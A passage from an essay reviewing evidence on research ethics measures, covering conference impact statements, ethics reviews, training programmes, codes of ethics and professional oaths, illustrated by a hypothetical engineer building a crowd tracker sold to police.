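This was a large change for a field in which two of 100 influential papers mentioned any possible harm, by Birhane and colleagues' count. Nanayakkara and colleagues studied 300 of the statements and found that they varied in how specific and certain they were. The statements covered privacy, jobs and the environment, and some included recommendations for limiting harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) assembled all 1,898 statements and compared how fully authors from different subjects, countries and kinds of employer engaged with the task. It concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance, and that conferences should be open about how they use the statements.

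NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. From 2021 it encouraged authors to discuss negative effects, gave them a checklist, and sent some papers to ethics reviewers, who could recommend rejection. That year it conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds.

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), David Liu and colleagues analysed 231 impact statements from 2021, along with the public ethics reviews. They looked at whom researchers held responsible for preventing harm, and whether researchers wrote as if they could do anything about it themselves. A researcher can acknowledge a harm in an impact statement but still disengage by making it someone else's responsibility, as Ines would if she wrote that police forces should take care to use her tracker lawfully.

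The rules still differ between conferences. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected papers that lacked a checklist, but it told authors that "no" was an acceptable answer if they gave a good reason. ICML asked for an impact statement, but authors with nothing particular to discuss could copy a supplied sentence saying that their work had many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICLR lets reviewers tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review.

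The most detailed recent results come from EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. Its authors answer 23 questions on topics such as data, experiments and risks, and in 2025 the organisers published the answers for all accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 3,214 of these checklists in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* They report that 53% of authors dismissed the question about whether they had discussed any potential risks. Some who answered yes cited a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. When authors answered "no" to a question that required a reason, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answers to its parts.

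The contradictions are hard to explain except by carelessness. The other figures are less damning than Jinnath and Zhao suggest. They think no author should dismiss the question about risks, but a paper on the grammar of medieval Latin may have no risks worth a paragraph. And the four-word answer "We release no data" fully answers a question about data licences. Still, authors answered the questions about experiments and computing far more fully than those about risks, even though the organisers had apparently told them the answers would be public.

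### What authors do after a reviewer objects

The quality of a statement doesn't establish whether researchers considered the consequences of their work or changed anything in response. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring conduct by tracking what researchers did to their projects. They began with 2,498 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds between 2022 and 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They then searched for later public versions, confirmed 446 by reading them, and compared each with the original submission and the reviewer's concern.

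| What authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

Authors left the research itself unchanged in 83% of cases. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing information that identified people, adding safety tests, or restricting who could download the data.

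Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often conceded points during the discussion period, when reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could reasonably expect the next conference's reviewers not to mention it.

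Three of the 25 authors whom the team invited agreed to an interview. One regarded peer review as mostly a way "to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin flip. The third accepted several criticisms as fair but saw the main one as a matter of presentation, and cut the disputed part of the paper. None of them sounded morally troubled. They treated an ethical objection like a complaint about a missing table, which is more a failure to notice a moral issue than an excuse for ignoring one. Three people are too few to represent the field.

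The 83% figure also needs caution. Reviewers can be wrong, and six of the 25 authors whose reviews the team read in full had already been following the practice in question. Nishi and colleagues did not count how often authors ignore technical objections after a rejection, so we can't tell whether authors take ethical objections less seriously. The resubmissions would not include projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, or the 641 flagged papers that were not rejected or withdrawn, whose authors had the strongest reason to do as the reviewers asked.

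### Boilerplate, bad timing and the lack of consequences

Strict enforcement can ensure that every paper has an ethics section, but not that authors think about ethics while writing it. USENIX Security, a leading conference on computer security, made such sections compulsory for 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. They interviewed 20 people in the field, several of whom warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the section.

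Language models also weaken one of Jinnath and Zhao's proposals, a minimum length for answers, because a model can turn "not applicable" into 50 fluent words in a second. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers seldom wrote ethics statements and, when they did, often failed to engage with the ethics of their own work. It suggests a better approach, in which conferences show authors excellent examples from earlier years and give them an extra page. It also argues that checklists lead researchers to see the whole subject as bureaucracy.

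Defenders reply that even a dull requirement can change what a profession regards as normal. Carina Prunkl and colleagues argued in 2021 that impact requirements could make ethical reflection a regular part of research. Security research offers some support, because a growing number of its papers discussed ethics even before USENIX required it. But Hantke and colleagues point out that the increase may reflect the growth of subfields that study people and so have more ethical questions to discuss. Publishing the answers also lets outsiders check them. Jinnath and Zhao could criticise the EMNLP checklists only because the organisers had released them.

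Timing is a harder problem. By the time Ines submits a paper, she has filmed the volunteers, trained the model and perhaps promised it to a customer. If a reviewer asks about demonstrators then, it is much easier for her to add a paragraph than to start again. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* proposes collecting the statements a week before the full paper is due, which might improve the writing but is far too late to change the data. Nishi and colleagues would go further and require a short ethics submission before authors can submit a full paper.

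Authors may apply what they learn from one paper to the next. A researcher who knows that the question is coming may choose a different dataset next year, and comparing two versions of one paper would not detect this. This hope is reasonable, but testing it would require following researchers, instead of papers, for several years.

Conferences also face a dilemma over whether the answers should affect acceptance. Authors have little reason to answer carefully if the answers don't count, but making them count gives authors a reason to hide harms. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers on a checklist had higher acceptance rates. Some authors had ticked "yes" for everything. More careful researchers may simply write better papers, but anyone who hears of the result will be tempted to tick "yes". NeurIPS accepts a "no" if authors explain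 it, which protects honest authors but lets them carry on as before.

Nishi and colleagues suggest a way to keep some pressure on authors without punishing candour. An author who resubmits a flagged paper would have to tell the new conference, in confidence, what kind of concern reviewers had raised and whether the author had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess it, and the ordinary reviewers would not be told. Authors could therefore no longer rely on new reviewers missing the concern. The scheme depends on authors telling the truth, and an earlier conference would have to share its records to catch those who don't.

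### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review addresses both timing and incentives by tying the review to funding. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from different disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or a conversation. It considers harms that ordinary review boards leave out, such as military use of a method or its effects on minorities who took no part in the study. The programme releases no money until the review is complete.

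Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), working with a large AI grant programme at the university. All the researchers who responded were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the margin of error for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%.

This 58% isn't fairly comparable to the 17% of flagged ICLR papers in which authors changed their methods or procedures. Nishi and colleagues compared actual papers, while the Stanford researchers reported on themselves to a university that funds them. "Influenced the design" could also mean anything from a new dataset to one more sentence about consent. A fair comparison would require someone to read the Stanford proposals and check, two years later, whether the researchers had done what they promised.

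The Stanford approach still makes more sense, because the panel asks Ines whom she plans to film before she has filmed anybody. She also can't take the same proposal to another panel that doesn't know about the question unless she gives up the grant. The approach should work best for researchers who simply hadn't thought of a harm, because they can still change their plans easily. For those who would rather not know, the panel works much like the informative default in the laboratory, since it asks the question whether or not they want to hear it.

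Opponents can fairly object that early review requires researchers to make predictions when they know least about what they will build. Ines's first proposal would have been about lost children and shopping centres, and a panel might have approved it without thinking of the police. Early review also doesn't cover research that companies fund themselves, unless they set up a similar process. Ines's company would need a second review when a new kind of customer appears, and that review should include the complaints folder.

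## Ethics training and coaching

A review panel can question Ines before a project starts, but it isn't there when she decides what to work on next. Ethics training is meant to prepare researchers to ask such questions themselves. In the United States, researchers with grants from the NIH or the National Science Foundation must take a course in the responsible conduct of research. These courses usually cover experiments on people and animals, authorship and data handling, but not what customers do with a finished product. Even so, much of the best evidence on ethics training comes from them.

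### What ordinary courses teach

Courses in research ethics teach facts better than judgement. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) combines the results of many evaluations. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) quotes the earlier paper's averages for three kinds of outcome, measured in standard deviations.

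| What the evaluations tested | Average improvement | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 27 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 47 |
| Moral judgement | 0.25 | 13 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.78 standard deviations lifts an average person above about 78% of people who haven't taken the course. An improvement of 0.25 lifts them above about 60%, and a course with no effect leaves them at 50%. Facts are also easier to test than moral reasoning. In one quiz, people pick which of several activities does not count as a contribution to a paper. The Defining Issues Test, a common measure of moral reasoning, presents several dilemmas and scores how consistently people put principles before self-interest and convention.

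Averaging these outcomes together can make short courses look better than they are. Watts and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.61 for courses shorter than eight hours and 0.39 for courses of 16 hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues suspect that many evaluators of short courses tested only knowledge. A laboratory that chose the shortest course for its high average might therefore improve only its staff's knowledge.

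Katsarov and colleagues analyzed different outcomes separately in a meta-analysis of 75 results from 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020. The most effective courses got learners emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Mainly intellectual discussion of ethical problems, often considered the gold standard, was significantly less effective. Ines might therefore learn more from rehearsing what she will say on Monday when her manager asks for better tracking in crowds than from debating whether police surveillance is just.

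Teaching official standards improved knowledge, but the courses that improved the other outcomes tended to leave the standards out. Katsarov and colleagues had predicted that rules would not improve judgement, because people can defer to a clear rule instead of thinking. The medical developer whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed described something similar.

Comparing courses that differ in many ways can't establish which difference mattered, since teachers who use role-play may also be more enthusiastic. Goddiksen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving some students a conventional text and others an interactive online platform. *Academic integrity across educational levels* (Johansen, Goddiksen and colleagues, 2026) reports that both groups understood academic integrity better afterwards, but neither group improved more.

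These evaluations also reveal very little about conduct at work. Katsarov and colleagues' behaviour category includes what people plan to do and how confident they are of doing it. Johansen and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, which found that few evaluators had checked whether students behaved better in the long term. Evaluations of business ethics teaching have the same problem. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* covers 25 programmes and reports a minimal effect on perceptions, behaviour and awareness. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) is more positive about focused workshops for professionals, but criticises many of the measures evaluators used.

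Surveys of people who have already had training are not encouraging. In 2020, Johansen and colleagues surveyed 3,297 students in Denmark, Ireland, Portugal and Switzerland, from upper secondary school to doctoral level. Doctoral students were better than younger ones at recognising plagiarism, but no better at recognising practices that are acceptable in some circumstances and not in others. Training was not consistently related to this second ability, which is the one Ines needs. Among the doctoral students, 14% admitted deleting data because of "a gut feeling that they were inaccurate". Some may have learned this from their teachers. In an earlier study of Danish chemistry students, 64% had discarded results only because they seemed wrong, and teachers had encouraged many students to delete anomalous data.

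DuBois, who helped develop the How I Think about Research questionnaire, directs a research centre that has studied NIH-funded scientists whose ethics training ranged from zero to more than 300 hours. Hours of training did not correlate with any of the variables the centre studies, which include moral disengagement and skill in making professional decisions. Universities may give the most training to people in the riskiest fields, which could hide a small benefit but is less likely to hide a large one.

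### Concern for the public during an engineering degree

Engineering courses are closer to Ines's situation, because engineers build products that other people use. Hess and Fore (2018) reviewed American attempts to teach engineering ethics and found that teachers mostly used codes of ethics, case studies and class discussion, but that their topics and methods varied widely. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) quotes the review's conclusion that many schools lack "an explicit focus on students' ethical development".

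The results of ethics training depend heavily on what researchers measure. Howland and colleagues followed 226 students at four American universities from 2015 to 2019. Their average score on eight questions about ethics and how to handle dilemmas rose from 5.6 to 5.9, a small gain over four years. Studies of moral reasoning have had mixed results. In one, neither a full semester of ethics nor a shorter module significantly improved scores on the Defining Issues Test. In another, engineering students who learned a method of ethical reasoning did better on a test of moral reasoning about engineering but not on the general test. They may have improved only on the kind of case they had practised.

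Harding and colleagues surveyed 450 engineering students twice, two years apart. The students' moral reasoning improved and more of them did voluntary work, but they also became more likely to cheat. The study did not test an ethics course, but it is a good reason not to treat higher moral reasoning scores as evidence of better behaviour.

For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech asked 326 students at four universities in Massachusetts how important it was to them to help people in need, improve society, be active in their community and promote racial understanding. On a four-point scale, their average answer fell from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the last. Cech blames a professional culture in which engineers decide what belongs to a technical problem and "what concerns they can bracket" (quoted in *How would you handle this?*). Ines's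 team sets the demonstrators aside in this way when it treats crowd tracking as a matter of accuracy in dense scenes.

Howland and colleagues repeated this part of Cech's study with almost the same four questions and 278 students. The average barely moved, from 2.97 to 2.95. Each result could be right for its own students, because the studies took place at different universities in different years, and Howland's students were at university during the 2016 presidential election and an intense national debate about race. Together, the results suggest that an engineering degree doesn't have to reduce concern for the public. But all of Howland's participants had volunteered for a survey about ethics, and two thirds of those who began it did not complete all three rounds.

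Cech uses "disengagement" to mean a loss of concern for the public, which is not what Bandura meant by the word. Howland and colleagues also measured moral disengagement in Bandura's sense, using a 24-statement scale scored from 24 to 120. The averages in the three rounds were 48.7, 47.7 and 48.4, so four years of engineering made no measurable difference to the overall score. Within that score, acceptance of displaced responsibility rose, while acceptance of diffused responsibility and of blaming victims fell. Yet more students came to reject the claim that risky uses of new technologies are "completely the responsibility of people who use them". People can evidently become more tolerant of an excuse in general even as they come to reject it in their own profession.

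In *Learning to prioritize the public good*, Cech and Finelli (2024) surveyed working engineers. Those who had learned about their responsibility for public welfare in engineering classes tended to have a stronger sense of that duty than those who had not. The difference was smaller for training at work or through professional societies. This is a weak reason to keep ethics in degree courses, because engineers who care about the public may be more likely to choose such classes and remember them.

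### A workshop for researchers who have broken the rules

*The Professionalism and Integrity in Research Program* (DuBois, Chibnall and colleagues, 2018) describes a more intensive approach, a programme at Washington University in St. Louis that was the first in the United States to retrain researchers who had violated research rules. It trained 39 researchers from 24 institutions between 2013 and 2015, and had trained 81 from 48 institutions by September 2018. Thirty-five of the first 39 led their own research, and 19 were full professors. They had most often failed to supervise their laboratories, broken rules on consent or animal care, or plagiarised. According to DuBois and colleagues, they generally had not meant to do wrong, but had taken on too much, given compliance a low priority, misunderstood the rules or communicated badly.

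Each participant first completes a set of tests and an interview about what went wrong. Groups of three to eight then sign a promise to keep their discussions confidential and meet for three days. On the first day, they talk about the values that drew them to research, the norms they expect other people to follow, and how bias and stress affect decisions. Asking what they expect of others is particularly relevant to moral disengagement because participants then find it harder to exempt themselves from the same norms.

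On the second day, each participant tells the group about the violation, and everyone helps work out how to avoid a repeat. On the third day, they discuss obstacles at their institutions and write a professional development plan with a few specific actions, usually with dates. Over the next two or three months, a staff member phones each participant two to four times to help them carry out the plan. Throughout, the programme teaches five decision-making habits: seek help, manage emotions, anticipate consequences, recognise rules and test assumptions.

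DuBois and colleagues evaluated the programme on all three kinds of outcome, though they had no independent record of conduct. The table gives some of the results. The scores for excuses and the decision exercise come from 24 participants, who took the tests before the workshop and a week after it. The ratings of conduct come from 20 participants who answered a survey an average of about 13 months later.

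| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of self-serving excuses | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Score in an exercise about research decisions | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| Trains staff in compliance and research quality (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Uses written procedures (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Checks own research operations (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Seeks help when uncertain (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Manages emotional responses (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.4 |
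| Communicates constructively (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant, but the others were. Excuses fell by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large drop, and DuBois and colleagues had corrected the scores for participants' wish to look good.

Without a control group, we cannot know how much of this the workshop caused. Most participants had just been through a year or more of investigation. A professor who has nearly lost a laboratory will probably supervise it more closely afterwards, even without attending a three-day workshop in St. Louis, and the university may be monitoring it too. The decision exercise also rewards the same five habits that the workshop teaches, so a week later, participants may simply have remembered which answers their teachers preferred.

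The ratings of conduct are even weaker evidence. Participants rated their behaviour "before" and "after" in the same survey, more than a year after the workshop. People who have paid for a course and worked hard at it have a reason to remember their earlier behaviour as worse than it was. The results are also missing 19 of the 39 participants, and those who had returned to old habits may have been less willing to reply. DuBois and colleagues tried to get reports from the participants' institutions but failed, possibly because the institutions treated misconduct as a confidential personnel matter.

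Still, the survey was anonymous, which counts in the programme's favour. Participants also did not report managing their emotions better, although the programme taught that, and they probably would have if they had merely wanted to please their teachers. The programme holds several workshops a year, so DuBois could test it properly by randomly assigning applicants to an earlier or a later one and asking both groups' laboratory staff, before the later workshop, what had changed. He would have to exclude anyone whose violations put patients or animals at immediate risk.

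The habits the programme teaches are plausible ways to prevent violations. DuBois's centre also interviewed 52 researchers whose institutions had nominated them for both influential work and integrity. They held regular meetings, looked at raw data themselves and used written procedures. They also worked about 60 hours a week, less than the programme's participants. These habits may prevent violations, or well-run laboratories may simply have time both to keep them and to follow the rules.

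The programme would need changes to suit Ines. Its participants had broken rules, while she is doing what her employer asks. Most of them also ran a laboratory and could introduce a new procedure immediately. DuBois acknowledges that the programme can't control the environment researchers return to, so its staff repeatedly tell them to concentrate on what they can change, which may not be much for a junior engineer.

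The written plan and the phone calls would transfer more easily. A plan such as "I will think more about society" would be useless because nobody could tell whether Ines had carried it out. She could instead write that by 1 March she will read the last six months of complaints and ask Tomas, who decides on such sales, whether the police contract allows the tracking of demonstrators. If a coach phones on 2 March and she hasn't done it, she will have to explain why. She might still make excuses, but she would have to say them aloud to someone who doesn't work for the company.

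### Five minutes of writing, or years of meetings

Three days and a series of phone calls are expensive, so researchers have looked for something quicker. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (Bruton, Brown and colleagues, 2019) evaluated a writing task that took three to five minutes. Questionable research practices are doubtful habits that fall short of fraud, such as changing a study's design to please a funder. The team recruited 201 American scientists and randomly assigned 98 of them to write about how they set an example of integrity and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The team hoped that people who had just described themselves as honest would be reluctant to contradict themselves. The other 103 wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong.

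All the scientists then rated 15 questionable practices from 1 to 7. Those who had written about their own integrity found the practices about as defensible as the others did (3.01 and 2.94) and were no less willing to use them (2.83 and 2.63), with neither difference statistically significant. Those who had written about their integrity also agreed somewhat more with rationalisations for such practices (2.71 and 2.34), but this difference could be chance (p = .074). Bruton and colleagues nevertheless discuss it as a possible harm of the exercise. Some people may feel entitled to a small lapse after being reminded of how good they are, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The idea deserves another test, but the result is too uncertain to show that the writing task backfired.

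The experiment also doesn't prove that reflection is useless, because both groups reflected on ethics. A group that wrote about the weather might have been more willing than either. Part of the reasoning behind the task has also weakened. Bruton and colleagues cited a 2012 experiment in which people reported more honestly if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom, but the journal retracted that paper in 2021 because of fabricated data.

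In an exploratory analysis, scientists in the comparison group who mentioned harm to other individuals, such as patients, were less willing to use the practices than those who did not (2.21 versus 2.89). Among those who had written about their own integrity, mentioning other people made no difference. The scientists chose what to mention, so the difference may have arisen because more considerate scientists thought of patients on their own. Bruton and colleagues suggest that a future exercise should ask people to think about how a practice affects others rather than about their self-image. Ines, for example, would write about a demonstrator's walk home instead of her own principles.

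Other evidence suggests that flattering people's self-image is risky. Bruton and colleagues cite a study by Antes and others in which students who had taken a research ethics course were less willing to accept moral responsibility for their actions. Such courses have also made some trainees overconfident about handling ethical problems. These risks may also apply to newer teaching methods. McOwen, Paretti and Kim, in *Early Insights from a Coding Framework for Narratives of Engineering Practitioners*, describe a course in which 66 engineering students wrote about their values, read the stories of working engineers, and revised their statements after studying professional codes. One story is about a product manager for AI platforms who wants to "build cool stuff" without hurting anyone. The instructor thought the students engaged well, but few answered the optional survey, so it is too early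 to know whether the course made them more responsible or only more satisfied with their values.

Evans and van der Steen (2026), in *Research integrity in practice*, studied a Dutch team that researches dementia and the end of life. The team met every two weeks for two years, and monthly after that, to discuss an invented dilemma for half an hour to an hour. Senior researchers took part alongside doctoral students and interns. In eight short essays, the junior members wrote that they had come to see problems from their colleagues' points of view, and one said that the meetings let them practise difficult conversations.

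This evidence is encouraging but thin. The participants wrote their essays for their own project leader, who also analysed them, although a researcher from outside the team analysed them independently. Evans and van der Steen say that future research should examine whether such training changes how people conduct research. The meetings might help Ines most with the step Rest called moral character, because it is easier to object to a police contract after practising on an imaginary one.

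### Athletes and soldiers

Few researchers have tested training against moral disengagement itself, but Maria Kavussanu and colleagues (2021) did so in sport in *A Moral Intervention Reduces Doping Likelihood in British and Greek Athletes*. They randomly assigned whole clubs, rather than individuals, to one of two courses because teammates would have told each other what they had learned. One course covered the moral side of doping, including the excuses athletes make for it. The other gave information about banned substances, as ordinary anti-doping education does. Afterwards, athletes in both groups reported less moral disengagement, expected to feel guiltier if they doped, and said they were less likely to dope in a hypothetical situation. These changes were still present months later.

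Random assignment makes this a stronger design than the St. Louis evaluation, but both groups took a course. Since both improved, some of the change may have come from the attention participants received or from answering the same questions several times. The outcomes were stated attitudes and a hypothetical choice, and nobody tested the athletes' blood.

*Effectiveness of Battlefield-Ethics Training During Combat Deployment* (Christopher Warner and colleagues, 2011) examines whether ethics training changed soldiers' conduct. An American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers received the training about halfway through a 15-month deployment in Iraq. Officers showed their own soldiers film clips and led discussions about them. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers anonymously before the training and 421 from the same brigade three months after it. The share who reported unnecessarily damaging or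 destroying private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a member of their unit for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

The changes are striking, and the questions were about specific acts instead of general attitudes. But every company in the brigade received the training, so there was no untrained group to compare over the same months. Exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so misconduct could have fallen without any training if the fighting eased between the surveys. Soldiers who had just heard from their officers that such damage was unacceptable might also have been less willing to admit it, even anonymously.

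Ines's company could copy the method more easily than the content. A short film about a person the police followed home would work as well in an office as a war film did in Iraq, and a manager could lead the discussion. But athletes have a list of banned substances and soldiers have the laws of war, so their teachers know which conduct to discourage. Machine learning researchers disagree about which systems are harmful, so a trainer who told them crowd tracking is wrong would be taking a side. The trainer could still ask them to find out what the police do with the tracker and say who approved the sale.

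A soldier who smashes up a house is usually disobeying orders, so an officer who condemns it has the military's support. The manager leading Ines's discussion, by contrast, may have signed the police contract. If the discussion avoids that contract, the engineers will conclude that ethical scrutiny applies only to other companies.

### What the better programmes have in common

The more promising programmes share several features, but this is an inference from a handful of studies. Nobody has tested whether adding or removing a single feature changes the results, and teachers whose programmes fail are less likely to publish.

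Participants in these programmes worked on situations from their own jobs. The researchers in St. Louis discussed their own violations, the soldiers discussed the treatment of civilians while still dealing with them, and the most successful courses in Katsarov's meta-analysis asked learners how they would deal with a problem. People deciding what to do next can't rely on a general opinion about honesty. A useful session for machine learning researchers would therefore be about a dataset or customer the team already has.

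The St. Louis programme and the Dutch team also continued for months or years, unlike Bruton's writing task. The 300 hours of ordinary training suggest that time alone is not enough. How people use that time probably matters more, and in St. Louis they spent it carrying out a plan that someone else would ask them about.

People with the power to change the work also took part. Most participants in St. Louis ran their own laboratories, officers led the sessions in Iraq, and senior researchers joined the Dutch meetings. This fits Fida and colleagues' finding that the excuses workers see around them matter more than their own. Companies tend to send junior staff on courses because their time is cheaper. But Ines can already describe the harm, and training would not give her the authority to rewrite the police contract. If her company can afford only one place in a workshop, it should probably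 send Tomas.

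## Codes of ethics, oaths and qualifying examinations

Suppose Tomas comes back from the workshop determined to be careful, and six months later a police force offers the company its largest contract yet. He can decide that following people home from a demonstration is really "crowd safety", or that this police force is different. A written standard should make this kind of reinterpretation harder, because it specifies the conduct before money is at stake. If the company already has a written rule against selling to police forces that follow peaceful demonstrators, Tomas can still sign the contract, but he has to break a rule he accepted when he had nothing to gain from breaking it.

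A code of ethics sets rules, an oath adds a personal promise to keep them, and a qualifying examination makes people study them before they may practise. All three depend on how the rules are worded. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, two professional bodies, warn in the preamble to their *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty". For example, Tomas could promise to serve the public interest without any unease, since finding lost children is in the public interest too.

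### Showing developers a code

The ACM also has its own code, which it intends as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

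Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, on subjects such as collecting user data, copying other people's code and being honest with customers. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any situation, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

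The experiment is good evidence that handing people a code does little, but it is a weak test of codes in general. The comparison group had also just read about ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the ACM's text added to a vague reminder. Nobody had promised to follow the code, nothing happened to those who ignored it, and all the answers were choices made in a task. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a moderate effect. In the situation about user data, 59% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two options, compared with 46% of the others, but that gap could easily be chance.

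McNamara and colleagues modelled their study on an experiment with business students, which also found no effect. Nobody seems to have repeated their study with developers since, although critiques of AI ethics guidelines rely on it, including *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Experiments with codes in other fields have had mixed results. In a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, which McNamara and colleagues cite, codes had little influence on computer abuse, such as sabotage and fraud, while denial of responsibility had a greater influence. This is what one would expect if people read and agree with a rule but decide that applying it is somebody else's job.

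An unplanned result may be more useful to teachers. When the researchers asked whether students had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But Ines carried on after reading a news report, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways or may simply have known which answer had turned out badly.

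### Honesty oaths in the laboratory

In theory, an honesty oath reminds people of their standards and makes excuses less convincing. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 such oaths in an online experiment with 21,506 British and American participants. People earned money in a sorting task, reported their own earnings, and paid 35% of the reported sum as a tax that went to the Red Cross. The table shows results for a few of the oaths.

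| Oath | Average share of earnings reported | People who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| A plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| A promise to report the income from this task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| The plain promise, with a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| The plain promise, with "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
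| The plain promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The plain promise, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths did significantly better than no oath. The best one named the exact report that people were about to make. People reported 92.4% of their earnings when they had to type this oath out and 86.9% when they ticked a box. Appeals to honour, character and trust did little. Similarly, the scientists in Bruton's study did not behave better after writing about their own integrity. However, none of the oaths was significantly better than the plain promise once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is provisional.

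The stakes were also tiny, since all the cheating together cost the Red Cross £738, about 14 pence for each person who cheated. And these oaths are about honesty, which isn't quite Ines's problem, because she tells no lies about the crowd tracker. To use this result, her company would have to ask her for a statement that could be a lie, such as "I have read the complaints we received since the last release". She would type it on the release form, so she could no longer avoid the folder without lying.

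An oath seems to work better when the person who relies on it knows about it. In *Why do oaths work?*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) had 607 people play a game in which an adviser knew how good an investment was, an investor didn't, and the adviser earned more if the investor bought. About 10% of advisers were always truthful without an oath, about 40% when they had sworn one the investors didn't know about, and about 75% when the investors knew about it. Much of the effect therefore came from advisers not wanting to look bad to the investor. The demonstrators will never meet Ines, so a promise she makes privately to her employer would probably affect her less than one the company publishes.

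### Bankers, accountants and investment advisers

Researchers have studied conduct at work mostly in finance. Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in a bank to swear an oath that includes putting customers' interests first. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained actors to 201 advisers at two Dutch banks. Each actor posed as a customer with €12,000 in savings who wanted to buy a car for €8,000. According to an independent budgeting institute's calculator, the customer should keep €3,800 in reserve and so did not need a loan, but the bank would profit from one.

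When the customer did not mention the oath, 46.3% of the advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. When the customer began by asking what the banker's oath was for, 29.9% did. When the customer asked instead how the bank protected its clients' interests, 35.8% did, which was not significantly different from 46.3%. The advisers did not know that anyone was studying them, so this is much better evidence than answers to a questionnaire.

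But this is evidence for reminding advisers of the oath, rather than for the oath itself. The law had required all of these advisers to take the oath, and nearly half still pushed a loan the customer didn't need. Kingsuwankul and colleagues point out that some may have feared a complaint from a customer who knew about the oath, in which case the reminder worked as a threat. In an earlier survey, two thirds of the financial staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

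A 2016 law required Dutch accountants to swear an oath, which made it possible to test the effect of the oath itself. *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study by Jonas Heese and two colleagues. They compared companies whose finance chief had an accounting degree, and therefore had to swear, with companies whose finance chief had no such degree. After the oath, companies with sworn finance chiefs manipulated their reported profits less, both through aggressive accounting and by cutting spending on things like maintenance to meet a target. The study covers only the first three years, and finance chiefs with accounting degrees may have been changing for other reasons. Still, it measured what companies did and found no effect when only the chief executive, who doesn't usually run the accounts, had sworn.

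The same profession also shows the limits of an oath. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that hundreds of accountants at large Dutch firms were involved in cheating in exams. Their professional body considers this a breach of the oath, and a disciplinary court can ban offenders from practising, temporarily or permanently.

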